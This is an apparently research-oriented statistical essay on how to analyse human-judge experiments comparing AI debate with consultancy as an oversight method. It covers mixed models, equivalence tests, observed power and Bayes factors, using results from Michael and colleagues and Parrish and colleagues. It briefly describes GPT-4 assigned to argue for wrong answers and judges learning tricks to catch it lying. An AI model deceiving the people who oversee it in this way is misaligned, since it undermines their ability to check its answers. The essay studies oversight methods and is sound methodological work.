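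Suppose 100 judges all answer the same 20 questions, ten after debate and ten after consultancy, with the two sets swapped for half of the judges. The study would collect 2,000 judgments, but if the true gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of questions alone contributes a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, no matter how many judges take part.

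Averaging each judge's answers and comparing the averages does not solve this. As Baguley (2012) explains in *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, the averages no longer contain the variation between questions. The usual remedy is a mixed model with crossed random effects. A mixed model is a regression that estimates an average effect together with how much it varies between groups. "Crossed" means that each judge sees many questions and different judges can see the same question, so neither grouping sits inside the other. For a correct verdict, the model might be

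log-odds = β₀ + β₁D + uⱼ + vⱼD + w_q + x_qD.

Here D is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of being right. β₁ is the effect of debate for a typical judge and question. Some judges may be better than others and some questions easier, which uⱼ and w_q account for. Debate may also help some judges and some questions more than others, which vⱼ and x_q account for. The software estimates the spread of each term and widens the interval for β₁ accordingly.

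Repeated questions matter less in the study by Michael and colleagues because each condition had only 1.0 to 1.6 sessions per question, so most of the variation between questions already appears as ordinary scatter between sessions. Each story had somewhat more sessions, so the team compared the variance of verdicts about the same story with the variance of all verdicts. If the story largely decided the outcome, the variance within stories would be much lower. For human consultancy it was 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall, and in the other three conditions it was higher within stories than overall. This is a weak test with only two or three sessions per story, but it shows no sign of a large problem.

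### Too few judges for the normal curve

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is right when the standard error is known almost exactly. When the standard error depends on differences between judges, a study with 19 judges gives only a rough estimate of it, because those judges may by chance be unusually alike.

The t-distribution allows for this. Its multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of judges minus one. With 19 judges the multiplier is 2.10, which makes the interval 7% wider than one based on the normal distribution. With six judges it is 2.57, which makes the interval 31% wider. A study with 500 judgments from six judges still needs the 2.57 multiplier.

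The simplest method, which needs no special software, is to calculate the difference between each judge's accuracy in the two conditions and put a t-interval around the average of those differences. This works if every judge did a reasonable number of sessions in both conditions and few questions recur. A judge with only one consultancy session will have an accuracy of 0% or 100% in that condition, which adds a lot of noise.

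Two popular shortcuts are less helpful with so few judges. Clustered standard errors, which adjust the ordinary formula for correlation within groups, tend to be too small when there are few groups. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws the data and measures how much the estimate varies. The software package *evalci* (2026) redraws whole clusters, which is much better than redrawing single judgments, but with six judges it can only redraw the same six people. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal approximations altogether below a few hundred data points. For clustered questions, it favors a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy.

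### The study's own mixed model

Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed model to all four conditions, using human debate as the reference. The model had one term for each judge's general skill and another for their relative skill in each condition. The gap between human debate and human consultancy was still just significant (p = 0.0487).

The coefficient for human consultancy was −0.7 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a correct verdict were about twice as high in debate. The p-value implies an interval for that ratio of about 1 to 4. For a typical judge, the estimates correspond to 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy, almost the same gap as in the raw figures. Software for such models usually calculates p-values from the normal distribution. If the software did so here, switching to a t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

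When the model includes judges, their relative skill varies much more in AI consultancy (a variance of 2.8) than in human consultancy (0.3) or AI debate (0.6). After adding the variance of 0.2 for general skill, the model predicts that a judge one standard deviation below average would get 52% of AI consultancies right, and a judge one standard deviation above average would get 97%. In human debate, the same two judges would score 79% and 90%. Some participants had apparently learned how to catch GPT-4 lying. Notes from the study's feedback sessions list several tricks, such as asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, which could give away the right answer.

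This also explains why the coefficient for AI consultancy was 0.0, as though it were exactly as good as human debate, when its raw accuracy was 4 points lower. The coefficient describes a judge of middling skill. When skill varies widely, the worst judges score far below that judge, while the best have little room to score above, so average accuracy is lower than the middling judge's. Calculating a gain in percentage points from such a model requires averaging its predictions over judges instead of converting the coefficient directly.

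We can use these variances to make a rough correction to the GPT-4 contrast. They imply that verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of about 0.3 in AI consultancy and 0.12 in AI debate. If all 19 participants had shared the sessions equally, the design effects would be 1.9 and 1.4. The standard error of the difference would then rise from 6.4 to about 8 points, and with the t multiplier the interval would be roughly −19 to +15 points. The interval could be wider if fewer people judged these sessions, or narrower if the variance of 2.8, estimated from only four sessions per judge, is too high.

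The model leaves out stories, questions and debaters. Omitting debaters may matter most, because the same few people argued in many sessions, and one skilled liar could have lowered accuracy in every consultancy he took part in.

### When the model will not converge

Software fits a mixed model by searching step by step for the parameter values that best fit the data. In small studies of judges, the search often fails to settle on a set of values, and the software reports that the model did not converge.

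One cause is that the model is too complicated for the data. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that this is the usual cause, and that a better search algorithm seldom helps. Four sessions per judge and condition are too few to estimate well how debate's benefit varies between judges, let alone whether the benefit correlates with skill.

Another cause is a judge with a perfect record. On the log-odds scale, 100% accuracy is infinite, so the best-fitting value for that judge grows without limit. Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2016), in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*, call this quasi-separation and show that it can make the usual methods fail even with a lot of data. Any study whose best judges make no errors is at risk, as the 36 correct verdicts out of 36 illustrate.

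An easy first check is to refit the model with several search algorithms. In *The contributions of proficiency and semantics to the bilingual sentence superiority effect*, the researchers got a convergence warning, tried every algorithm their software offered, and found that the main estimates agreed to three decimal places. Dropping the suspect term also changed almost nothing, so they kept their results. For a null result, comparing the standard errors is important too, because they determine the width of the interval.

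If the estimates disagree, researchers usually simplify the model. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* did this in a stated order, removing correlations between terms, then the variation in more complex effects, then whichever remaining terms had the least variance. A fixed order is much better than trying models until one works, which Kimball and colleagues warn invites cherry-picking. In a comparison of protocols, the variation in gain between judges should be among the last terms removed, because removing it can make the interval too narrow. An inconclusive study may then appear to rule out a worthwhile gain.

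However, *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) found in simulations that always fitting the fullest model protects against false positives but substantially reduces power. It recommends using the data to choose which terms to keep. That is reasonable with hundreds of judges, but data from 19 may fail to show real variation in gain, so a cautious team would report the interval both with and without the term for that variation.

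Kimball and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model with weakly informative priors, which are mild starting assumptions that treat log-odds effects beyond 5 in either direction as improbable but possible. These priors keep the estimate finite for a judge who never errs, and let a team choose its full model before collecting data. Bates and colleagues had already argued that such priors don't fix a model that is too complex for the data. Both can be right, because a prior can handle a judge who never errs but can't supply missing information about how gains vary. With few judges, the interval will depend partly on the prior for that variation, so researchers should try more than one prior.

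### Changes during data collection

None of these methods corrects for differences in how the conditions were run. Michael and colleagues say that their data collection was "not perfectly controlled". It ran from February to August 2023, but they developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Participants joined and left at different times, and some worked much faster than others.

Judges also learned as they went. They saw the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. By the time the consultancies began, many had months of practice with debates, which may have made them better at judging in general. But they were new to consultancy, so part of debate's 10-point lead could come from their familiarity with debate. The mixed model can adjust for who judged each condition, but it has no term for when they judged or how much practice they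 had.

The size and direction of this bias are unknown. Collecting more sessions in the same order would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be biased. Randomly assigning each session to a condition from the first day would remove the bias and require no extra judgments.

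## Testing whether an effect is absent or too small to matter

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were 2 points less accurate after debate than after consultancy. The standard error was about 6.4 points if we treat the judgments as independent. An ordinary significance test assumes that the true gain is zero, so it cannot show that a worthwhile gain is absent. To show that, we have to assume that a worthwhile gain exists and check whether the data contradict this assumption.

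### Two one-sided tests

Drug researchers often need to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits Schuirmann and Westlake with the most common method, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann set out in 1987. Lakens's 2017 primer, *Equivalence Tests*, explains it for psychologists. For a measured gain d with standard error SE, the steps are:

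1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin Δ, the smallest gain or loss that would matter.
2. Assume that the true gain is Δ or more, and calculate (d − Δ)/SE. If the result is −1.645 or lower, reject gains that large.
3. Assume that the true effect is a loss of Δ or more, and calculate (d + Δ)/SE. If the result is 1.645 or higher, reject losses that large.
4. Conclude that the protocols are equivalent only if both tests reject. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence.

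The cutoff is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because each test looks in only one direction, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 5% of the time. "Equivalent" means the true gain lies between −Δ and +Δ, which is a weaker claim than that it is zero. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, describe the procedure as a test of whether the observed effect would be surprisingly small if a meaningful effect existed.

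Even with two tests, the chance of a false finding of equivalence is at most 5%. The true gain cannot be both above +Δ and below −Δ, so at most one of the two assumptions is true. A false finding requires rejecting the true assumption, and the test of that assumption does so at most 5% of the time.

There is a shortcut. Rearranging the two conditions gives

d + 1.645 × SE ≤ Δ and d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −Δ.

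The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% beyond each end. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, stress that the interval and the tests give the same decision. The interval is more useful to readers because they can compare it with a margin of their own.

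Lakens gives an example of a null result that passes an equivalence test. An earlier study had found that people judged others' morals more harshly after exposure to organic food. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.13. The 90% interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.25, inside the margin of ±0.384 that the replicators took from Simonsohn's rule. They could say that any effect was smaller than 0.384 points, which they could not have concluded from a non-significant result alone.

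### The GPT-4 result

For AI debate against AI consultancy, the 90% interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 6.4, or about −12.5 to +8.5 points. It extends past −10, so we cannot conclude that the two protocols are equivalent within 10 points, let alone 5.

A laboratory that cares about only one direction needs only one of the tests. It can use step 2 to check whether the gain falls short of its threshold, or step 3, which is the non-inferiority test.

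| Claim about debate | Threshold | p-value, independent judgments | p-value, standard error 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds less than the threshold | 10 points | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Adds less than the threshold | 5 points | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Costs less than the threshold (non-inferiority) | 10 points | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Costs less than the threshold (non-inferiority) | 5 points | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Differs by less than the threshold either way (equivalence) | 10 points | 0.11 | 0.15 |
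| Differs by less than the threshold either way (equivalence) | 5 points | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Only one of these tests succeeds. If the judgments are independent, the data narrowly rule out a 10-point gain, but not a 5-point gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points.

Even the one success disappears if clustering makes the standard error 14% larger, which takes a design effect of only 1.3. The rough correction based on the study's own mixed model raised the standard error to about 8 points, which gives a p-value of 0.08 with 18 degrees of freedom. A laboratory that wanted a 2.5% error rate in each direction would use the 95% interval, whose upper end is 10.5 points even without any correction.

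A 10-point gain is also a high threshold here. Judges were already right in 80% of the AI consultancies, and the estimated ceiling was 92.5%, so debate would have had to close about four fifths of that gap to produce a 10-point gain. The GPT-4 result is therefore inconclusive for a laboratory that would act on a 5-point gain. For a laboratory that needs 10 points, it is at best weak evidence that debate doesn't help enough.

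### Studies that cannot pass

With a standard error of 6.4 points, Michael and colleagues could not have shown equivalence within 10 points even if the two observed accuracies had been identical. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 6.4 = 10.5 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin. Shao and colleagues call this half-width the precision floor. At a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, 63% of the survey comparisons they examined were too imprecise for any independent prediction to pass an equivalence test.

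In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in Switzerland news excerpts written by journalists, rewritten by ChatGPT, or generated by ChatGPT from a headline and a summary. They found no significant differences in perceived quality. They then ran equivalence tests with a margin of 0.2 on a five-point scale, which gave evidence that any differences in perceived quality were smaller than that margin.

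Willingness to read AI-generated news in future did not pass the test, although the rewritten and original groups differed by just 0.01 in the regression. The standard errors for this question were 0.124 and 0.127, about twice those for quality. These imply floors of 0.204 and 0.209, just above the margin. Gilardi and colleagues correctly said that they could not rule out small effects, but the regression's standard errors suggest that answers this varied could not have ruled them out, whatever the difference between the groups.

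An estimate can fail an equivalence test even if it is close to zero and looks precise, and so can one that is far from zero but not significant. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) compared AI coding agents that first made a plan with agents that started work immediately. Under a tight budget, planning lowered the success rate by 10.0 points, with one missing outcome counted as a failure. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and the equivalence test with a 10-point margin gave p = 0.50 because the estimate fell exactly on the margin. The data were compatible with both no penalty and a 20-point penalty.

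### Reporting the tightest margin

Turning the procedure around gives the smallest margin that would have passed, which is the kind of bound that Koobs and Koning would report instead of a verdict. For a margin that is the same in both directions, it is

|d| + 1.645 × SE,

the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (2019) names it the B-value. For the GPT-4 contrast it is 12.5 points. A laboratory interested only in gains can use the upper end of the interval, and conclude with 95% confidence that debate adds less than 8.5 points. If the standard error is 20% larger, the bound becomes 10.6.

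*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to test whether AI models can tell when someone has interfered with their internal computation. Ferrara altered the computation in some runs but not others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Guessing would tell the two kinds of run apart 50% of the time, and the models did so 50.07% of the time over 11,216 paired trials. The tightest margin around 50% was 0.15 percentage points.

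The bound covers only what he measured, the models' explicit reports. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. A study of human judges could similarly rule out a gain in accuracy but miss an improvement in how well judges know when they are right.

Ferrara also trained a model to report such alterations and found that it did so almost perfectly, which showed that the experiment could detect the ability. This check matters more for a null result than for a positive one. If judges ignored the arguments and guessed, they would score about 50% with any protocol, and a large enough study would seem to show that the protocols were equivalent. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the gain with human debaters is some evidence that the judges could benefit from debate, although the gain was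 only just significant.

Every study has a tightest margin, but in a small study it can be too wide to be useful. With ten judgments per condition and equal accuracy of about 80%, it would be roughly 30 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether giving older and newer versions of AI judges the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The facts changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Because they had not chosen a margin beforehand, they call the 0.143 figure an "exclusion bound" and do not claim equivalence.

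### Significant and still negligible

Suppose a study collects 20,000 independent judgments per condition and finds 75% accuracy with consultancy and 76% with debate. The standard error of the difference is 0.43 points, so the difference is significant (p = 0.02), and its 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Because that interval lies within a margin of 5 points either way, the protocols are also equivalent at that margin.

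These findings are compatible because the significance test rejects a gain of exactly zero and the equivalence test rejects gains of 5 points or more.

To show that an effect is too small to matter, the whole interval around the estimate must lie within the margin. Wang and colleagues tested whether job seekers' preferences for five safeguards in AI hiring changed as the system's error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The effect of human involvement on their choices fell by 4.6 points, which is within the 5-point margin, but the 90% interval ran from −6.7 to −2.5 points. The interval excluded zero and extended past the margin, so the change was distinguishable from zero and the researchers could not dismiss it as negligible.

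### Power calculated from the observed effect

Reviewers who see a null result often ask whether the study had enough power. Some researchers reply by calculating the power it would have had if the true effect were equal to the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey explained in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value.

Let z be the size of the observed effect divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level,

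observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The p-value is 2Φ(−z), so it depends on z and nothing else. Anyone who knows the p-value can calculate observed power without seeing the data. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to about 50%, and the p-value of 0.75 for the GPT-4 contrast corresponds to 6%.

Observed power is below about 50% for every non-significant result, so a null result would make even an excellent study of a useless protocol look underpowered. Among null results, observed power is highest when the p-value is just above 0.05, which is when the data fit "no effect" worst. People tend to treat a null result from a high-powered study as good evidence of no effect, so using observed power would lead them to rank null results backwards.

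Calculating the power to detect a fixed gain, chosen for its practical importance, avoids this circularity. If judgments were independent, Michael and colleagues had about a 44% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% with GPT-4. This helps explain why a null result was likely, but it cannot replace the interval after the data are collected.

Suppose two studies each have 80% power to detect a 10-point gain, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. In the first, the observed gain is zero and the 90% confidence interval extends up to about 6 points. In the second, the observed gain is 6 points, which is not significant (p = 0.09), and the interval extends up to about 12. Both results are null, but only the first rules out a 10-point gain.

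### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. To compare "no effect" with "some effect", we have to say what effect sizes we would expect if there were an effect. This assumption is called a prior. For debate, we might use a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. Gains and losses would then be equally likely, and about two thirds of them would be smaller than 10 points.

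If there is no effect, the measured gain varies around zero with a standard deviation s, which is the standard error. If there is an effect, the true gain varies too, with standard deviation τ, so the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). The Bayes factor in favor of no effect is the height of the narrower normal curve at the measured gain d, divided by the height of the wider one:

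BF = √((s² + τ²)/s²) × exp[−(d²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²))].

With d = −2, s = 6.4 and τ = 10, the Bayes factor is about 1.8, meaning the data are about 1.8 times as probable if debate has no effect as they are under the alternative. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 64%. Researchers commonly treat Bayes factors below 3 as weak evidence.

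The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Gains expected if debate has an effect | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| Centered on zero, standard deviation 5 points | 1.2 |
| Centered on zero, standard deviation 10 points | 1.8 |
| Centered on zero, standard deviation 20 points | 3.1 |
| Centered on zero, standard deviation 50 points | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation 10 points, but gains only | 2.3 |
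| Centered on 10.5 points, standard deviation 5.3 points | 3.8 |

The wider priors favor "no effect" because they spread the alternative over large gains and losses that the data contradict. A standard deviation of 50 points gives almost a third of the probability to changes of more than 50 points in either direction, although judges who are already right 80% of the time cannot gain more than 20. A Bayes factor of 7.5 is therefore mostly evidence against an unrealistic alternative, rather than evidence that debate is useless.

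The last row uses the estimate from human debates as the prior, so it compares no effect from GPT-4 debates with an effect about as large as that of human debates. The data favor no effect by nearly 4 to 1. This is the most relevant comparison for someone who expected the human result to carry over, but it does not count against a smaller benefit. The data are only 1.7 times less likely under a gain of exactly 5 points than under no gain.

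All these figures assume independent judgments. If the standard error were 20% larger, the Bayes factor for the 10-point prior would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

### The region of practical equivalence

"No effect" in these calculations means a gain of exactly zero, but the laboratory would be just as willing to drop debate if the true gain were half a point. The software package *baymedr* (2019) also calculates Bayes factors for equivalence and non-inferiority designs. According to its documentation, researchers should set the equivalence interval before they analyze the data.

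Another Bayesian method uses the margin directly. Researchers mark out a region of practical equivalence, such as −5 to +5 points, and calculate how probable it is that the true gain lies inside. The calculation again needs a prior. With the normal prior of 10 points, and no special probability given to zero, the updated distribution for the GPT-4 contrast has a mean of

d × τ²/(s² + τ²) = −2 × 100/141 ≈ −1.4 points

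and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. It gives a 63% probability that the gain lies within 5 points of zero, and 93% that it lies within 10. The probability of a gain above 5 points is about 12%.

Under a common rule associated with the psychologist John Kruschke, two conditions count as practically equivalent only if the whole 95% interval from this distribution lies inside the region. Here the interval is about −12 to +9 points, so with a margin of 10 points the contrast fails this test, as it did with TOST. A laboratory could instead act on the probabilities. If debate were easy to try, a 12% chance of gaining more than 5 points might well justify another experiment.

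With a flat prior, the probability of a gain above 10 points is 3%, and above 5 points it is 14%. These figures match the one-sided p-values, but the p-values are not probabilities for the gain itself. Lakens points out in *Equivalence Tests* that the two kinds of analysis can be used to answer complementary questions, so researchers can report both. For GPT-4, the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion because 163 sessions provide too little information for any of the methods.

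### The objection that margins are arbitrary

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and no formula supplies the margin. Critics can reasonably object that a researcher who calls two protocols "equivalent within 10 points" has merely decided that a 10-point difference is too small to matter. This is a good reason to distrust a margin given without justification, particularly if the interval only just fits within it.

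The subjectivity of choosing a margin is a poor reason to go back to significance tests, because they also impose a margin, which depends on the sample size. With a standard error of 6.4 points, an observed gain becomes significant only at about 12.5 points. Researchers who write "no difference" whenever p exceeds 0.05 are in practice treating observed gains of up to about 12.5 points as nothing, and with a smaller study they would ignore even larger ones. Tomek and colleagues argue that subjectivity is not a flaw here, because stating and justifying a margin lets other people dispute it.

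A field can also agree on a margin. In drug testing, the 90% interval for the ratio between two formulations must by convention lie between 0.80 and 1.25. These limits are partly arbitrary, but a company cannot adjust them to suit its own trial. Debate researchers have no equivalent convention.

Without an established margin, researchers can show how much the result depends on the one they choose. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five safeguards passed at their preregistered margin of 5 points. At 3 points, the right of appeal and the right to opt out still passed, but explanations and bias audits did not. The interval for explanations ended at 3.04 points, so readers should not make much of its failure at 3 points or its success at 5.

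*Equivalence Tests* adds that passing the test shows only that an effect is smaller than the stated margin, not that it is too small to matter to anyone. Someone who cares about smaller effects can run a larger study. For debate with GPT-4, it would be premature to argue about whether the margin should be 3 or 5 points, because the existing data cannot rule out a gain of 8.

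## The two 2022 reading-comprehension studies that found debate did not help

The GPT-4 comparison rests on 163 sessions, but an experiment from the year before collected thousands of judgments and also found no benefit from debate. In that experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers. Later that year the group added counter-arguments and again found no benefit, this time with only 16 judges. Neither paper gives a confidence interval for the effect of the arguments, but the published figures are enough to reconstruct one well for the larger study and roughly for the smaller.

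### One argument for each answer

The questions came from an early version of QuALITY, the dataset that Michael and colleagues later used. Most were about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories, and for each question one writer defended the correct answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each writer had 500 characters for the argument and could attach one to three snippets, which are quotations of up to 250 characters from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

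The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could search the whole story. In the first condition, they had only the story. In the second, they also saw both writers' snippets and could click on one to jump to that part of the story. In the third, they saw the snippets and the arguments.

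Three workers judged each question in each condition, and no worker judged the same question in more than one condition. Workers rotated through the conditions in a random, counterbalanced order, so practice could not favor one condition, as it may have in the study by Michael and colleagues.

Parrish and colleagues report that workers were most accurate with snippets alone and least accurate with only the story. They also break accuracy down by how the wrong answer option was selected. Some wrong options had fooled earlier readers who were short of time, some were the best distractors according to people who had read the whole story, and about half met both criteria.

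| Wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers and was the best distractor | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Was the best distractor only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy in every row. If half the questions belong in the top row and the rest divide evenly between the other two, overall accuracy was 67.2% with the story only, 73.2% with snippets, and 70.6% with both snippets and arguments. With that split, adding arguments lowered accuracy by 2.65 points. Other splits give a loss of 2.2 to 3.1 points.

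### Reconstructing the interval

The public dataset contains 2,944 arguments, two for each question, which makes 1,472 questions and 4,416 judgments per condition. The experiment was probably larger, since the team held back arguments about stories in QuALITY's non-public test set. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.732 × 0.268 / 4,416 + 0.706 × 0.294 / 4,416) ≈ 0.0096, or 0.96 points.

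The 95% interval runs from −4.5 to −0.8 points. Taken at face value, this is evidence that the arguments did slight harm, rather than a null result.

The judgments are not independent, because each worker made an average of about 23 per condition. Workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, and Parrish and colleagues report correlations of 0.15 to 0.43 between a worker's accuracies in different conditions. If skill carries over fully between conditions, this correlation r is the share of the variation in workers' scores that comes from skill rather than chance. The design effect is then about 1/(1 − r), or between 1.2 and 1.8.

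That value could be too low, because some people may be good at using arguments in particular, and a correlation between conditions would not show this. Questions about the same story may also be similarly difficult. On the other hand, differences in general skill largely cancel out when the same workers serve in every condition. A cautious reader could try several values.

| Design effect | 95% interval for the effect of adding arguments |
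|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 to −0.8 points |
| 2 | −5.3 to 0.0 points |
| 4 | −6.4 to +1.1 points |
| 17 | −10.4 to +5.1 points |

The design effect would have to be about 17 for the data to be consistent with a gain of 5 points. The 5-point threshold came from comparing debate with consultancy at 74% accuracy, and it applies reasonably well here because judges with snippets were right 73% of the time. There was also room for such a gain, since Michael and colleagues cite 89% accuracy for people who answered QuALITY's harder questions without a time limit, even with four answers to choose from instead of two.

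The 14 writers are also a sample, and a better group might have written more helpful arguments. If the effect of the arguments varied across writers with a standard deviation of 5 points, this would add a standard error of 5/√14, or 1.3 points. The upper end of the interval would then rise to about 2.4 points, assuming a design effect of 4 and using a t multiplier for 14 writers. So for a laboratory that needs a 5-point gain, the single-turn result is an informative null under any reasonable assumption about clustering. The team released its judgments, so anyone can replace these guesses with a mixed model with terms for workers, questions and writers.

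### What the arguments were added to

In this experiment, two people with opposing goals each searched the story for the best evidence for their side, and judges in the snippet condition saw what both had found. These judges already had part of a debate, so the null result is informative about what the written arguments added to that evidence.

A laboratory might care more about the combined effect of evidence and argument, because a debater normally supplies both. Snippets and arguments together raised accuracy by about 3.4 points compared with the story alone. The interval is 1.5 to 5.3 points if the judgments are independent, and 0.7 to 6.1 points with a design effect of 2. By this comparison debate helped somewhat, and a gain of 5 points is still possible.

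Snippets alone raised accuracy by about 6 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 8 points for independent judgments. This shows that the workers were paying enough attention to benefit from help, and that the study was large enough to detect the benefit.

The arguments may have failed because judges hardly read them. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with both snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments total 1,000 characters, or around 170 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read. Judges who saw arguments must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story.

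In a follow-up survey of 91 frequent workers, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled, and 19 fit neither group. Too few workers ignored the arguments to hide a large benefit to the rest. If 23% of judges (21 of 91) ignored them and the true average effect was 1.1 points, the top of the interval for a design effect of 4, the effect on the other judges would be about 1.4 points (1.1/0.77). Workers who reported reading the arguments were also no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

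Judges favored longer arguments, even though arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones. Every ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument defended.

There is only weak evidence that debate failed to help because judges had too little time. In a pilot with different judges, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may be too short. They think a likelier problem is that the opposing writers worked independently, so neither could point out what was wrong with the other's argument. They therefore regard their result as weak evidence against debate in general.

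### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, with one rebuttal for each side. Judges answered once after reading the original arguments and again after reading the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, judges saw snippets without arguments. Judges could consult the story in both conditions and had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds.

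Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with "abstain" in the middle. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only if a judge was less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the team wanted, so the team raised that threshold to 75%.

Under the original bonuses, judges who had read arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained 7.1%. Judges who saw only snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained 7.7%. Under the stricter bonuses, judges were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without, but they abstained on about a fifth of the questions. The accuracy gain depends on how we score those abstentions.

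| Treatment of abstentions | Gain from arguments, original bonuses | Gain from arguments, stricter bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | −2.6 points | −2.0 points |
| Count as half right | −2.9 points | −0.8 points |
| Leave out | −3.3 points | 0.0 points |

Arguments produce no gain however abstentions are scored. Counting an abstention as half right treats it as a coin flip, which makes sense if the laboratory needs an answer to every question. Leaving abstentions out makes more sense if someone else can check the questions that judges decline, but then the number of abstentions also matters. Under the stricter bonuses, arguments made judges abstain slightly more often, 22.0% of the time compared with 19.6% without them.

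The rebuttals themselves made almost no difference. Under the original bonuses, the share of correct answers fell by 0.6 points between the first and second judgments when judges read rebuttals, and did not change when they saw only snippets. Under the stricter bonuses, it rose by 4.1 points with rebuttals and 3.4 points without them. The rebuttals' effect was therefore −0.6 points under the original bonuses and +0.7 points under the stricter ones.

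### What thirteen judges can detect

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's averages across conditions. They found no significant effect of arguments on accuracy. The only test statistic they report, F(1,12) = 13.2, is for how the change in bonuses affected the slider ratings, so it doesn't show how precisely they measured the effect of arguments.

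In this kind of test, the 12 in brackets is the number of judges minus one, so the analysis used 13 of the 16 judges. If the accuracy test used the same judges, it compared 13 pairs of averages, however many questions each judge answered.

The estimated average gain is −1.7 points, leaving out abstentions and averaging over both judgments and both sets of bonuses. The 95% interval extends 0.60 standard deviations of the judges' individual gains (2.18/√13) either side of that estimate. The paper does not report that standard deviation or how many questions the judges answered, so the interval depends on an assumption. A study with 13 judges has 80% power only if the average gain is at least about 0.85 standard deviations.

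| Standard deviation of judges' measured gains | Gain detectable with 80% power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.3 points | −4.7 to +1.3 points |
| 10 points | 8.5 points | −7.7 to +4.3 points |
| 15 points | 12.8 points | −10.8 to +7.4 points |
| 20 points | 17.0 points | −13.8 to +10.4 points |

We can get some idea of which row is realistic. Even if arguments affected every judge equally, their measured gains would differ by chance. For a judge who is right 80% of the time and answers m questions in each condition, chance contributes a standard deviation of

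√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / m).

Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points if each judge answered 50 questions per condition, and 13 points if each answered 20. Real differences between judges would increase it, so a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points is plausible unless the judges answered well over 50 questions per condition. The result rules out a 5-point gain if the standard deviation is 10 points, but not if it is 15.

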